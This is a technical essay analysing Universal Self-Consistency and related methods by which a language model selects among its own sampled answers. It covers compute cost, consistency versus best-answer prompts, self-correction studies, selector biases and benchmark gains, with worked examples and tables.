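The model reads about as many tokens when selecting an answer as it writes when sampling the candidates, but reading is cheaper because the model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, whereas it has to write a reply one token at a time. If a provider charges five times as much for a written token as for one the model reads, sampling eight candidates costs as much as reading 20,000 tokens, and selecting among them costs as much as reading about 4,050. The total is 9.6 times the cost of one answer, and sampling accounts for 83% of it. Sixteen candidates cost about twice as much as eight, which isn't worth paying if accuracy stops rising at eight.

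An estimate of how much text the selector reads must sometimes include the question as well as the candidates. A prompt for choosing among summaries may include the source document, as Ontalvilla and colleagues' prompt does. With eight summaries of an average GovReport document, the document would be about two thirds of the text.

The waiting time depends on how the program runs the calls. If it samples all the candidates at the same time, selection can start once the longest one is finished. A one-line reply from the selector then adds little time beyond reading the prompt. If the selector first writes a 250-token comparison, the number of tokens written one after another rises from about 500 to 750.

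### Reading a new prompt or reusing stored work

The model has to process all 4,000 or 8,000 tokens again when it selects a response, even though it wrote them. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for the next one. The model can't reuse these results for selection because they depend on all the text before each token. In the selection prompt, Response 3 comes after Responses 0, 1 and 2, which weren't there when the model wrote it.

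Part of the work of processing the selection prompt grows faster than the prompt's length. A standard model relates each token to all earlier ones, so a text of L tokens has about L²/2 pairs. Eight candidates of 500 tokens each have about 1 million pairs in total when processed separately, but 8 million when combined in one prompt. With 16 candidates, the total rises from 2 million pairs when separate to 32 million when combined. The total time grows less steeply, because much of the model's other work is proportional to the number of tokens.

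Oh and Lee's vector-based method keeps each candidate separate and can reuse its stored results, so the model has to process only the six tokens added to each response. That is 48 tokens for eight candidates and 96 for 16.

### Measured time and memory

Oh and Lee measured how much USC added to the time and memory needed to generate 10 candidates.

| Model | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
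| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.5% |

Their own method added at most 0.9% to the time and almost nothing to the memory. USC might have taken less time with the original prompt, because their version has the selector explain its choice before naming it. The percentage for memory may be smaller on the 70B model because the model itself takes up much more memory. All these figures also depend on the hardware, which was one graphics processor for the 8B models and four for the 70B model.

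Assuming each of the ten candidates took a tenth of the sampling time, selection took about as long as generating 0.7 candidates with Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0 with Llama-3.3-70B and 1.8 with Qwen3-8B. Generating the other nine candidates takes much longer than choosing among them, so a user who wants to save money should first consider whether the task needs ten candidates.

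## Asking for the most consistent answer or for the best one

Asking a selector for the best answer need not take more compute than asking for the most consistent one, because only a few words of the prompt have to change. But the two requests require different information.

### Why agreement should be easier to judge

A selector needs only the candidates to find the most consistent one. If five responses answer 25 and three answer 40, the prompt contains all the information needed to identify the majority. Finding a correct candidate also requires some way to tell what is true, such as solving the problem independently, checking the steps or recalling facts from training.

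Chen and colleagues had a reason to avoid asking the model for the best answer. A month before the USC paper, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the models of the time could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Xinyun Chen and Denny Zhou worked on both papers.

Even when the prompt contains two programs in full, it may take a lot of work to see that they return the same results. Some correct answers, though, are very easy to check. In the problem about Henry's 60-mile bike trip, the three stretches have to add up to 60, so 25 passes (20 + 25 + 15 = 60) and 40 fails (20 + 40 + 15 = 75). Anyone can also check a Countdown solution by doing the arithmetic. So the argument for choosing the most consistent answer is strongest on questions where the selector can't easily check an answer.

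### Eight candidates with a shared error

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the bike problem. Five leave out the second stop and answer 40, and three give the correct answer, 25. A selector that perfectly follows the instruction to choose the most consistent answer returns 40, which is wrong, while a perfect judge of correctness returns 25.

Real selectors are weaker than this. A weak selector might be twice as likely to choose any given candidate that meets its criterion as any given one that doesn't. Asked for the most consistent answer, it chooses one of the five matching candidates, which are wrong, with probability 10/13, so it is right 23% of the time. Asked for the best answer, it is right with probability 6/11, or 55%. The table also shows the opposite pool, in which the five matching answers are correct and the other three are wrong.

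| Selector | Right when 5 are wrong alike and 3 are right | Right when 5 are right and 3 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Consistency, perfect | 0% | 100% |
| Consistency, weak | 23% | 77% |
| Best answer, weak | 55% | 77% |
| Best answer, perfect | 100% | 100% |

If the majority answer is wrong, a selector that is better at finding it picks a wrong answer more often. The two weak selectors do equally well when the majority is right, so in this example asking for the best answer is never worse if the model judges agreement and correctness equally well. Asking for the most consistent answer can do better only if the model judges agreement better than correctness. If it judged agreement perfectly and correctness only weakly, asking for consistency would do better as long as the majority was right in more than 70% of such pools.

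The scores for the weak judge of correctness may be too high, however, because they assume that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, and in USC the same model does both jobs. A model that answered 40 in five of eight attempts may well favor 40 when it reads the candidates. If it is twice as likely to choose a given candidate when that candidate has the popular answer, right or wrong, it scores 23% on the first pool and 77% on the second, the same as the weak consistency selector. To do better, it has to get information from reading the candidates that it didn't use when writing them, and adding up the three stretches of the trip would be enough.

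### Asking for the most detailed summary

The criterion can also be a quality other than correctness. Chen and colleagues asked PaLM 2-L to choose the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one. In the table below, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, ROUGE-Lsum measures shared sequences of words, and BERTScore uses a neural network to compare meanings, so a paraphrase can raise the score.

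| Benchmark | Measure | Most consistent | Most detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | ROUGE-1 | 40.2 | 42.4 |
| | ROUGE-2 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| | ROUGE-Lsum | 35.1 | 36.9 |
| | BERTScore | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| SummScreen | ROUGE-1 | 31.7 | 33.0 |
| | ROUGE-2 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| | ROUGE-Lsum | 19.8 | 22.0 |
| | BERTScore | 58.3 | 58.3 |

On GovReport, asking the model for the most consistent summary raised ROUGE-1 by 1.7 points over picking one at random. Asking for the most detailed summary instead raised it by another 2.2 points, a large gain for a change of instruction.

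Length could explain much of this. Researchers usually report ROUGE-1 as an F-score,

$$F = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

where $m$ is the number of matching words, $c$ the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference. Suppose the reference has 500 words and a 300-word summary matches 160 of them. The score is 320/800, or 0.40. Now add 100 words, of which only 30 match. The score rises to 380/900, or 0.42, about the same increase as on GovReport. In general, extra words raise the score whenever the share of them that match is more than half the current score. At 0.40, one match in five words is enough to break even, and common words such as "the" and "of" supply many of those.

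Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, repeated an earlier experiment and found that longer text inflated a score. A model had to write sentences containing given keywords and then improve them using its own feedback. The sentences grew longer with each round, and the score kept rising even when the new versions added no keywords.

Making a summary longer can raise its ROUGE score only so far, because each word in the reference can be matched only once. GovReport's 500-word references leave plenty of room for more matches, but SummScreen's are only about 100 words. On SummScreen, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore hardly changed, which is consistent with the extra words adding little relevant content. On GovReport, all four measures rose, so the detailed summaries there probably covered more of what the references cover.

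Chen and colleagues don't report the lengths of the chosen summaries. A baseline that always takes the longest candidate, without a selection call, would help settle the question. If it also scored 42.4 on GovReport, choosing by word count would work as well as the selector. ROUGE doesn't measure factual accuracy, so even a real gain in coverage wouldn't show that the extra details are true.

### A judge prompt against USC

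*Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* compares USC with a prompt that asks the selector to judge the answers. The selector was again Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike plain USC, the judge prompt included worked examples, but the researchers also tested USC with them, which makes the comparison fairer. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model that wrote the candidates | Plain USC | USC with worked examples | Judge prompt with worked examples |
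|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.1 | 61.9 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 48.5 | 46.1 |

Adding worked examples to USC changed its average by at most 0.3 points, so the examples don't explain why the judge prompt did worse. The 0.4-point difference for GPT-4o is too small to mean much, since reordering the candidates changed USC's average on the GPT-4o-mini set by 0.6 points. The other two differences are larger, at 1.4 and 2.4 points. The 2.4-point difference is in the last row, the only one where the selector had generated the candidates.

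The judge prompt beat USC with worked examples in eight of the 21 combinations of writer and benchmark. Much of its overall deficit comes from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. On GPT-4o-mini's candidate answers to those questions, plain USC scored 46.0%, USC with worked examples 39.9% and the judge prompt 34.3%, while a random pick would have scored about 41.3%.

Position bias can't push the score below that of a random pick, but chance could have. With 198 questions, a random selector's score has a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points, so a shortfall of 7 points is at least two standard deviations. But this was also the most striking of many results, which makes chance a more plausible explanation than it would be for a single test. The judge may instead have favored wrong answers, which would be plausible for an 8-billion-parameter model reading convincing mistakes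 about graduate-level science.

The researchers wrote their own judge prompt, which differs from USC's in more than the selection criterion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the criterion's effect. They describe the judge method as scoring answers as well as selecting one. A cleaner test would change only the words "most consistent" and "based on majority consensus" in USC's prompt. A stronger selector might also reverse the result, since it would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

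### Self-correction in 2023

The wider dispute is about whether a model can tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested this with self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again. The table shows accuracy before self-correction and after two rounds.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 41.8% |
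| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 36.5% |

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers in the same way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The model could therefore produce better answers on a second attempt, but it could not identify which answers needed one. Without the correct answers, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

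Asking a model to look for problems in its answer is a harsher test than asking it to select one, because the request may suggest that there are problems. After one round, Llama-2-70B scored 43.5% on GSM8K with a prompt that told it to report any serious problems, and 58.0% with one that told it to verify the answer and explain. Selection doesn't push the model to change an answer, because it only has to choose from a list.

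Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, lower than the 88.2% for a plain vote. They concluded that debate is mainly another way of reaching consensus, with the model doing the voting instead of a program.

### Choosing the best of one's own answers in 2024

Jiang and colleagues sampled several answers from a model at temperature 0.7, asked the same model to choose the best one, and compared its choice with a random pick from the same pool. They tested 14 models on GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests for which GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 10.

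On average, the models' choices were 0.8 points worse than a random pick on GSM8K, 1.0 points worse on TriviaQA and about equal on the other two benchmarks. Only two of more than 50 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement. Stronger models did slightly better. GPT-4-turbo's choices were better than a random pick by 0.7 points on GSM8K, 0.2 on TriviaQA and 1.7 on TruthfulQA. Llama-2-7B scored 37.1% on TriviaQA with random picks but 20.2% with its own choices.

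The scoring was slightly unfair to the selectors because it treated a reply that didn't name a valid candidate as a choice of the worst one. Picking a candidate at random instead would have been neutral. Usually fewer than 5% of replies were invalid, so this could hide a gain of perhaps a point, which is about the size of the gains the stronger models showed. It can't explain why their gains were so far from those originally reported for USC.

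In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, asking gpt-3.5-turbo for the best answer raised its accuracy on GSM8K by 1.1 points, from 75.3% to 76.4%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, asking for the most consistent answer raised it by 9.3 points. The two studies used different prompts and temperatures, and probably different versions of the model, so the criterion may not explain all of the difference. But there was room to improve on Jiang and colleagues' 75.3%. In Huang and colleagues' test, a version of gpt-3.5-turbo that scored 76.7% with one response reached 82.5% with a vote over three.

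One follow-up experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps to explain the failures. They replaced the wrong candidates for TriviaQA questions with correct answers to other questions, so that a question about a city might have a composer's name among its options. The models then chose correctly far more often than chance, so they could read the list, follow the instruction and name an option. They had trouble rejecting their own mistakes, which makes sense because a model samples an answer often only if that answer is plausible to it.

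Giving the selectors two or three times as many worked examples, or examples with written reasoning, made little consistent difference. Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which were trained partly to fill gaps in text instead of only to predict the next word, did better, beating a random pick by 4 to 6 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-word training may be part of the problem, but note that the models' training data may also have differed.

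### What changed with reasoning models

The models in those two studies had no reasoning mode. Newer models often check their own work as they write. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of several open-weight models and let them continue. The models often recovered, even those without special training for long reasoning. Sometimes they pointed out the error, and sometimes they corrected it without comment.

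That result weakens the general claim that models can't notice mistakes in their own reasoning, but it doesn't show that they can choose well among finished answers. The researchers planted the errors, which may make them easier to notice than errors the model made itself. A model in the middle of a solution can also recalculate the next step, while a selector has to compare whole solutions that each look complete.

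*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) provides more direct evidence from competition mathematics. NVIDIA researchers showed reasoning models summaries of several solutions and prompted them to compare these and select one, which gave modest accuracy gains over majority voting. To beat the vote, the models must have corrected more errors than they introduced, so they had some ability to judge correctness, whereas the older models in Jiang and colleagues' study could hardly beat a random pick.

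The same project gives a rough idea of how often such a judge chooses correctly. The researchers drew groups of 2 to 16 solution summaries from a large dataset, each with at least one correct and one incorrect solution. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, made about a million selections from these groups and chose a correct solution in about 565,000, a little over half. This is a good result if about a third of the solutions in each group were correct, but barely better than a random pick if half were.

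Prompts for judging correctness have also become much more demanding than USC's single instruction. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) includes one that tells the model to go through a solution's main proof sentence by sentence, quoting each sentence before commenting on it, looking for leaps in logic and rechecking complicated algebra in small steps. The model may also compare a sentence with the corresponding one in another solution. In the bike problem, this comparison would show that one solution subtracts the last 15 miles and the other doesn't, so the model would need to settle only that disagreement. This prompt requires a long written review of each solution, while USC requires a single line.

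### Prompted and trained selectors

The NVIDIA researchers used QwQ-32B's selections as training data. They discarded every case in which it had chosen an incorrect solution and trained their own models on the remaining 565,000. This training gave the resulting selector information from outside the model about which solutions were correct, so it no longer acts on instructions alone.

A gain from such a selector therefore can't show whether an ordinary model recognises its own correct answers, even when the same model also writes the candidates. In one test, NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter model did both, and the final answer was decided by a vote among eight selections, each made from a group of up to 16 solutions. Selection became unstable above 32 solutions, when they no longer fitted into one prompt.

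*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) extends this approach to small reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes instead of giving it examples to copy. Selection suits this kind of training because the model chooses from a fixed list, so a program can check every candidate once before training and then look up the reward for each choice. If the model wrote new answers, the program would have to check each one during training.

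With a trained selector, the reward matters at least as much as the wording of the prompt. A model rewarded only for correctness learns to choose whatever tends to be correct, which may include following the majority when the majority is usually right. It may also learn shortcuts, such as choosing longer solutions if those were more often correct in the training data. This training also needs problems whose answers a program can check, while USC was meant for tasks without such answers.

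### Preferences for one's own writing

Asking for the best answer gives the selector's preferences more influence over the result. A widely discussed concern is that models prefer their own text. In the older data that Żatuchin used, five models chose their own text about 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict. The 95% interval is −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no effect.

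The five models did all favour model-written text in general. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Results for other models are mixed. Of the 20 judges in a 2026 study that Żatuchin cites, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured those of others.

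In USC, such a preference mostly cancels out, because the same model wrote every candidate. Suppose the selector's impression of candidate $i$ is

$$s_i = q_i + b + t_i$$

where $q_i$ is the quality it perceives, $b$ is a bonus for its own writing and $t_i$ is the effect of style. The bonus is the same for all candidates, so removing it doesn't change which one comes first. The effect of style differs from one candidate to the next and can change the winner.

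For example, suppose a short, cautious, correct answer has a quality of 6 and no style bonus, and a long, confident, wrong answer has a quality of 5 and a style bonus of 1.5. If both also get a bonus of 2 for being the model's own writing, the scores are 8 and 8.5, and the wrong answer wins. It still wins without that bonus, by 6.5 to 6, but the correct answer would win if the style bonus were removed.

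The cancellation isn't always complete. Żatuchin cites a 2024 study which found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Some of a model's own samples contain more unusual wording than others, so a selector with this bias would favour the candidates most typical of its own writing. If a developer puts candidates from several models into one list, the bonus applies only to some of them and no longer cancels at all.

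### Length, confidence and format

There is little direct evidence on how much style affects a model's choice among its own answers, but a rewriting experiment by Jiang and colleagues provides some. When the rewritten sentences were mostly longer versions of the originals, the models preferred the later version 54.7% of the time. When the rewriting mostly gave the variables in a program longer and more descriptive names, they did so 53.3% of the time. Both figures are close to an even 50% split, so any preference for the more elaborate version was weak in these tests. A confident tone or greater length might have more influence when two answers disagree about a fact, because the selector may have little else to judge by.

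Asking for the most consistent answer limits the harm from a selector's biases when answers can be counted. If the selector reliably chooses from the majority set, a bias toward long answers or bullet points does not change the result, except when groups tie. When the selector is asked for the best answer instead, the same bias can lead it to choose a wrong answer outside the majority. Summaries and essays lack this protection because they have no clear majority set.

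A developer can also make the candidates look more alike before the selection. *GenSelect* (2025) describes a method that shows the selector summaries of long solutions instead of the full reasoning. It reports no significant benefit from including the full text, and a modest benefit in early tests from having another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, write new summaries. The summaries are partly meant to shorten the prompts, but having one model write them all should also reduce differences in length and format. Differences in confidence may remain, since the summaries are supposed to keep any backtracking and checking in the original.

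A developer can measure how much style matters by rewriting one candidate without changing its answer, for example by making it longer or removing its hedges, and then running the selection again with the order unchanged. Repeating the selection on the original list shows how often the choice changes anyway, and any changes beyond that rate are due to the rewriting.

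## How much selection gains over a single answer

Chen and colleagues found that USC scored higher than both a random pick and the greedy answer in all ten pairings of model and benchmark they tested. Gains were mostly smaller in later tests, and on free-form tasks USC sometimes scored below a single sampled answer.

### The 2023 results

In the table below, Chen and colleagues' scores for GovReport and SummScreen are ROUGE-1. The TruthfulQA scores are the percentage of answers that a trained judge model rated truthful, and the other scores are accuracy.

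| Benchmark | Model | Random pick | Greedy answer | USC | Gain over random pick | Gain over greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 2-L | 82.9 | 85.7 | 90.2 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| GSM8K | gpt-3.5-turbo | 68.5 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| MATH | PaLM 2-L | 28.0 | 30.8 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| MATH | gpt-3.5-turbo | 26.3 | 33.2 | 38.1 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| BIRD-SQL | gpt-3.5-turbo | 41.9 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
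| ARCADE | gpt-3.5-turbo | 26.8 | 26.0 | 30.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | PaLM 2-L | 62.9 | 62.1 | 67.7 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| TruthfulQA | gpt-3.5-turbo | 80.6 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GovReport | PaLM 2-L | 38.5 | 38.8 | 40.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| SummScreen | PaLM 2-L | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The largest gain over a random pick was 11.8 points, for gpt-3.5-turbo on MATH. Sampling at temperature 1.0 lowered the model's score by 6.9 points compared with its greedy answer, so more than half of the gain only made up for that loss. A user who made nine calls instead of one would gain the remaining 4.9 points.

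Sampling did not lower scores on TruthfulQA and ARCADE, where a random pick scored slightly higher than the greedy answer. TruthfulQA also measures how informative answers are, because a model can score well on truthfulness by giving noncommittal ones. For PaLM 2-L, informativeness rose from 94.6% with a random pick to 99.0% with USC, so USC did not gain truthfulness by choosing evasive answers.

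### How much of the possible gain USC captured

A gain of 7.3 points means more when the best possible gain is 13 points than when it is 30. The share of the available gap that a selector recovers is

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{selected}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

where $S$ is the score. A random pick has a share of 0% and the oracle 100%. The oracle scores below come from Chen and colleagues, and the shares follow from their figures.

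| Benchmark | Model | Random pick | USC | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 2-L | 82.9 | 90.2 | 96.2 | 55% |
| MATH | PaLM 2-L | 28.0 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 32% |
| BIRD-SQL | gpt-3.5-turbo | 41.9 | 45.5 | 53.3 | 32% |
| ARCADE | gpt-3.5-turbo | 26.8 | 30.1 | 40.5 | 24% |
| GovReport (ROUGE-1) | PaLM 2-L | 38.5 | 40.2 | 46.1 | 22% |
| SummScreen (ROUGE-1) | PaLM 2-L | 30.2 | 31.7 | 36.9 | 22% |
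| TruthfulQA | PaLM 2-L | 62.9 | 67.7 | 93.8 | 16% |
| TruthfulQA | gpt-3.5-turbo | 80.6 | 82.5 | 94.9 | 13% |

USC recovered more than half of the gap on GSM8K but less than a quarter on the summaries and TruthfulQA. The selector may be worse at comparing free-form answers, but the MATH result shows that recovery can also be low because of the limits of consensus. Answers on MATH can be counted, and a program that counted them perfectly would have recovered only 34% of the gap. Most of the gap there comes from questions on which a correct answer was present but did not have the most votes, and no consensus method can recover those.

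The same thing may happen on TruthfulQA, where most candidates may repeat a common misconception. But free-form answers have no vote count, so we can't tell from the published scores how much of the shortfall comes from wrong majorities and how much from the selector failing to choose correct ones.

Asking the model to choose the most detailed summary recovered 51% of the ROUGE-1 gap on GovReport and 42% on SummScreen, about twice as much as asking for the most consistent one. Some of that difference may come from the effect of summary length on ROUGE scores, as discussed earlier.

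### Why the oracle score is too high

The oracle's score includes candidates that score well by luck. Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. A single sample scores 70%, because a quarter of the guesses are right. With eight samples, at least one guess is right 90% of the time, so the oracle scores 96%. But lucky guesses look no different from unlucky ones, so even an ideal selector would still score about 70% and close none of the gap between a single sample and the oracle.

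A judge's errors have a similar effect. The judge models for TruthfulQA agree with human ratings about 90% to 95% of the time. Suppose all eight candidates are false and the judge misrates each one independently with probability 5%. The chance that it rates at least one as truthful is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, and it rises to 57% if the error rate is 10%. Similar answers will often get the same rating, so the real figures are probably lower, but some of the oracle's 93.8% for PaLM 2-L must come from such errors. If the true ceiling were 80%, USC's share of the possible gain would be 28% instead of 16%.

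ROUGE makes the problem worse for summaries, because small differences in wording change the score. If eight equally good summaries have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest will be about 5.7 points above the average. The gap between a random pick and the oracle was 7.6 points on GovReport and 6.7 on SummScreen, so wording alone could account for much of that gap.

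A researcher could reduce this problem by using one judge to choose the best candidate and another to score it. If the first judge rated a candidate too highly by chance, the second would usually not repeat the error.

Adding candidates can only raise the oracle score, while the expected score of a random pick stays the same. A selector that is equally accurate with 8 and 16 candidates would therefore appear to recover a smaller share of the gap between those scores at 16, so shares from pools of different sizes aren't comparable.

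### Gains on short answers in later models

Averaged over Oh and Lee's six short-answer benchmarks, USC scored higher than a single response by 3.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.4 for Qwen3-8B and 1.1 for Llama-3.3-70B. The gains vary a good deal by benchmark. This table gives them in points, calculated from Oh and Lee's scores.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
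| TriviaQA | 7.7 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| MATH | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K | 3.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 2.3 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

USC helped most on TriviaQA and MATH, where the models had to write their own answers, and helped little on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The larger Llama model gained less than the smaller one on five of the six benchmarks, mostly because it had fewer errors to correct.

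Oh and Lee don't report a separate greedy baseline, but Kang and colleagues report one for Llama-3.1-8B, along with results for the first extractable answer. LiveBench-Math is a set of mathematics problems published after the model's release, so the model is less likely to have seen them in training.

| Benchmark | Greedy answer | First extractable answer | USC, 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 12.2% | 17.7% | 21.1% |
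| GSM8K | 84.0% | 82.1% | 87.3% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| CRUXEval | 39.9% | 42.9% | 43.8% |

Here greedy decoding is the weaker baseline on three of the four benchmarks, probably in part because it gets only one attempt. If the greedy response rambles or ends without a usable answer, it scores zero, whereas the other baseline moves on to the next sample until it finds a usable answer. On LiveBench-Math, USC beat greedy decoding by 8.9 points, and taking the first usable answer beat it by 5.4. A developer whose model often breaks the required format might therefore get much of the benefit by retrying failed responses, without a selection call.

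Kang and colleagues also ran USC with 64 candidates. It scored 85.7% on GSM8K and 41.3% on CRUXEval, both lower than with eight candidates. The CRUXEval score was also 1.7 points below the score from taking the first extractable answer.

### Why the weakest model gained the most

*Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* compares USC with a random pick on its seven benchmarks, averaged over three runs.

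| Model that wrote the candidates | Random pick | USC | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.4 ± 0.3 | 69.4 ± 0.5 | 1.0 | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.1 ± 0.2 | 62.3 ± 0.5 | 1.2 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4 ± 0.5 | 48.4 ± 1.1 | 5.0 | 9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gained the most. It had more errors to correct, but selection also removed a larger proportion of them, possibly in part because its candidates varied more. At temperature 1.0, a small model probably makes more random slips than a large one, and selection can correct slips that most of the candidates don't share.

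The choice of selector is another possible explanation. Llama-3.1-8B made all the selections, so in the first two rows a weak model chose among stronger models' answers. GPT-4o might have gained more by selecting from its own candidates, but this can't be determined from the study because the writer's ability and its match with the selector changed together.

There is also no baseline for greedy decoding (temperature 0) here, which may make the five-point gain look better than it is. On MATH500, a random pick from Llama-3.1-8B's candidates scored 42.4% and USC scored 48.5%. In Kang and colleagues' test, the same model scored 48.0% on the full MATH test set with greedy decoding. The prompts and problems differ, but this rough comparison suggests that greedy decoding might have gained about as much as sampling five answers and selecting one.

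The gains also varied across tasks. Choosing among its own candidates, Llama-3.1-8B gained between 6.1 and 7.5 points on MATH500, DROP, HotpotQA and MMLU-Pro, but only 1.4 on the object-placement puzzles. On the team-allocation puzzles, USC lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.3 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 1.0.

### Gains and losses on free-form answers

USC was designed for free-form answers, so its results on them matter most. Oh and Lee tested it on five free-form tasks, including MBPP (short Python problems) and CNN/DailyMail (news articles to summarize). Each cell below gives the score for a single response, then the score for USC.

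| Task | Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 39.9 → 44.2 | 43.6 → 43.1 | 48.0 → 50.6 |
| HumanEval | Problems solved | 54.5 → 56.9 | 77.8 → 78.0 | 82.3 → 79.9 |
| MBPP | Problems solved | 64.8 → 68.4 | 81.0 → 83.0 | 84.9 → 86.2 |
| MS MARCO | ROUGE-L | 50.8 → 50.9 | 49.5 → 48.7 | 56.2 → 56.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1 | 30.9 → 30.3 | 29.8 → 28.6 | 25.4 → 25.4 |

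USC mostly improved results on code. All three models gained 1.3 to 3.6 points on MBPP and also improved on a version of it with more thorough tests. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B on HumanEval, where USC solved about four fewer of the 164 problems than a single response did.

Selection helps much less on prose. Only Llama-3.1-8B improved on MS MARCO, by a tenth of a point, and no model gained noticeably on the news summaries. Qwen3-8B did worse on both, and slightly worse on TruthfulQA. The gains that Chen and colleagues found on summaries therefore don't seem to carry over reliably to other models, prompts and kinds of text.

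These losses need an explanation, because even a selector that ignored the candidates' content should match a random pick on average. The single response may have come from different sampling settings, such as a lower temperature, which would make it a stronger baseline than a random pick. The selector may also have chosen summaries that were good in ways ROUGE doesn't measure, or it may have chosen badly.

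Other tests of free-form answers found little or no gain. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* includes two tasks in which GPT-4o wrote titles in a user's style, with examples of that user's writing in the prompt. USC raised ROUGE-1 from 15.2 to 15.4 for news headlines and from 43.0 to 43.7 for titles of scholarly papers. On LiveCodeBench, USC was no better than a random pick.

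Some of the more trustworthy figures for code come from Ontalvilla and colleagues, who averaged over repeated draws. With eight candidates, USC raised Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval score by 4.0 points and Qwen3 8B's by 0.7.

### Consensus on finance questions

Kankariya and Arık (2026), in *PoTRE*, report a case where consensus lowered the scores of much stronger models. They tested three Gemini models on 300 hard questions from PRBench Finance, a benchmark that asks for long professional answers. Experts wrote criteria for each question and gave each criterion a weight, which can be negative if the criterion describes a mistake. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total weight of those criteria divided by the total of all positive weights.

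The table compares a single answer with a consensus of 8 or 16 answers on these questions, with scores multiplied by 100. It also gives accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions with short answers.

| Model | Finance: single | Finance: 8 | Finance: 16 | Exam: single | Exam: 8 | Exam: 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.6 | 18.7 | 18.9 | 35.4 | 39.1 | 37.3 |
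| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0 | 23.5 | 24.3 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 42.2 | 46.2 | 46.0 |

Consensus improved every model's exam score, but with eight answers it lowered all of their scores on the finance questions by 2.5 to 4.9 points. Using 16 answers hardly helped the finance scores.

Kankariya and Arık call this baseline majority voting. Two long finance answers almost never match word for word, so something other than a plain count must have picked the majority answer. A model probably did, which would make the baseline close to USC, but the description doesn't establish that. The result is therefore better evidence about consensus on long answers in general than about USC's prompt.

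Consensus could lower such a score by favoring answers that make only the most common points. Suppose three answers are scored on ten equally weighted criteria. Answer A meets only the four criteria that all three answers meet. Answers B and C each meet those four and two more that no other answer meets. A random pick scores 53 out of 100 on average. But A is the most typical answer, with a total Jaccard similarity of 1.33 to the others, compared with 1.17 for B and for C. Choosing A gives a score of 40, the lowest of the three. Whether this happened with the Gemini models is unknown.

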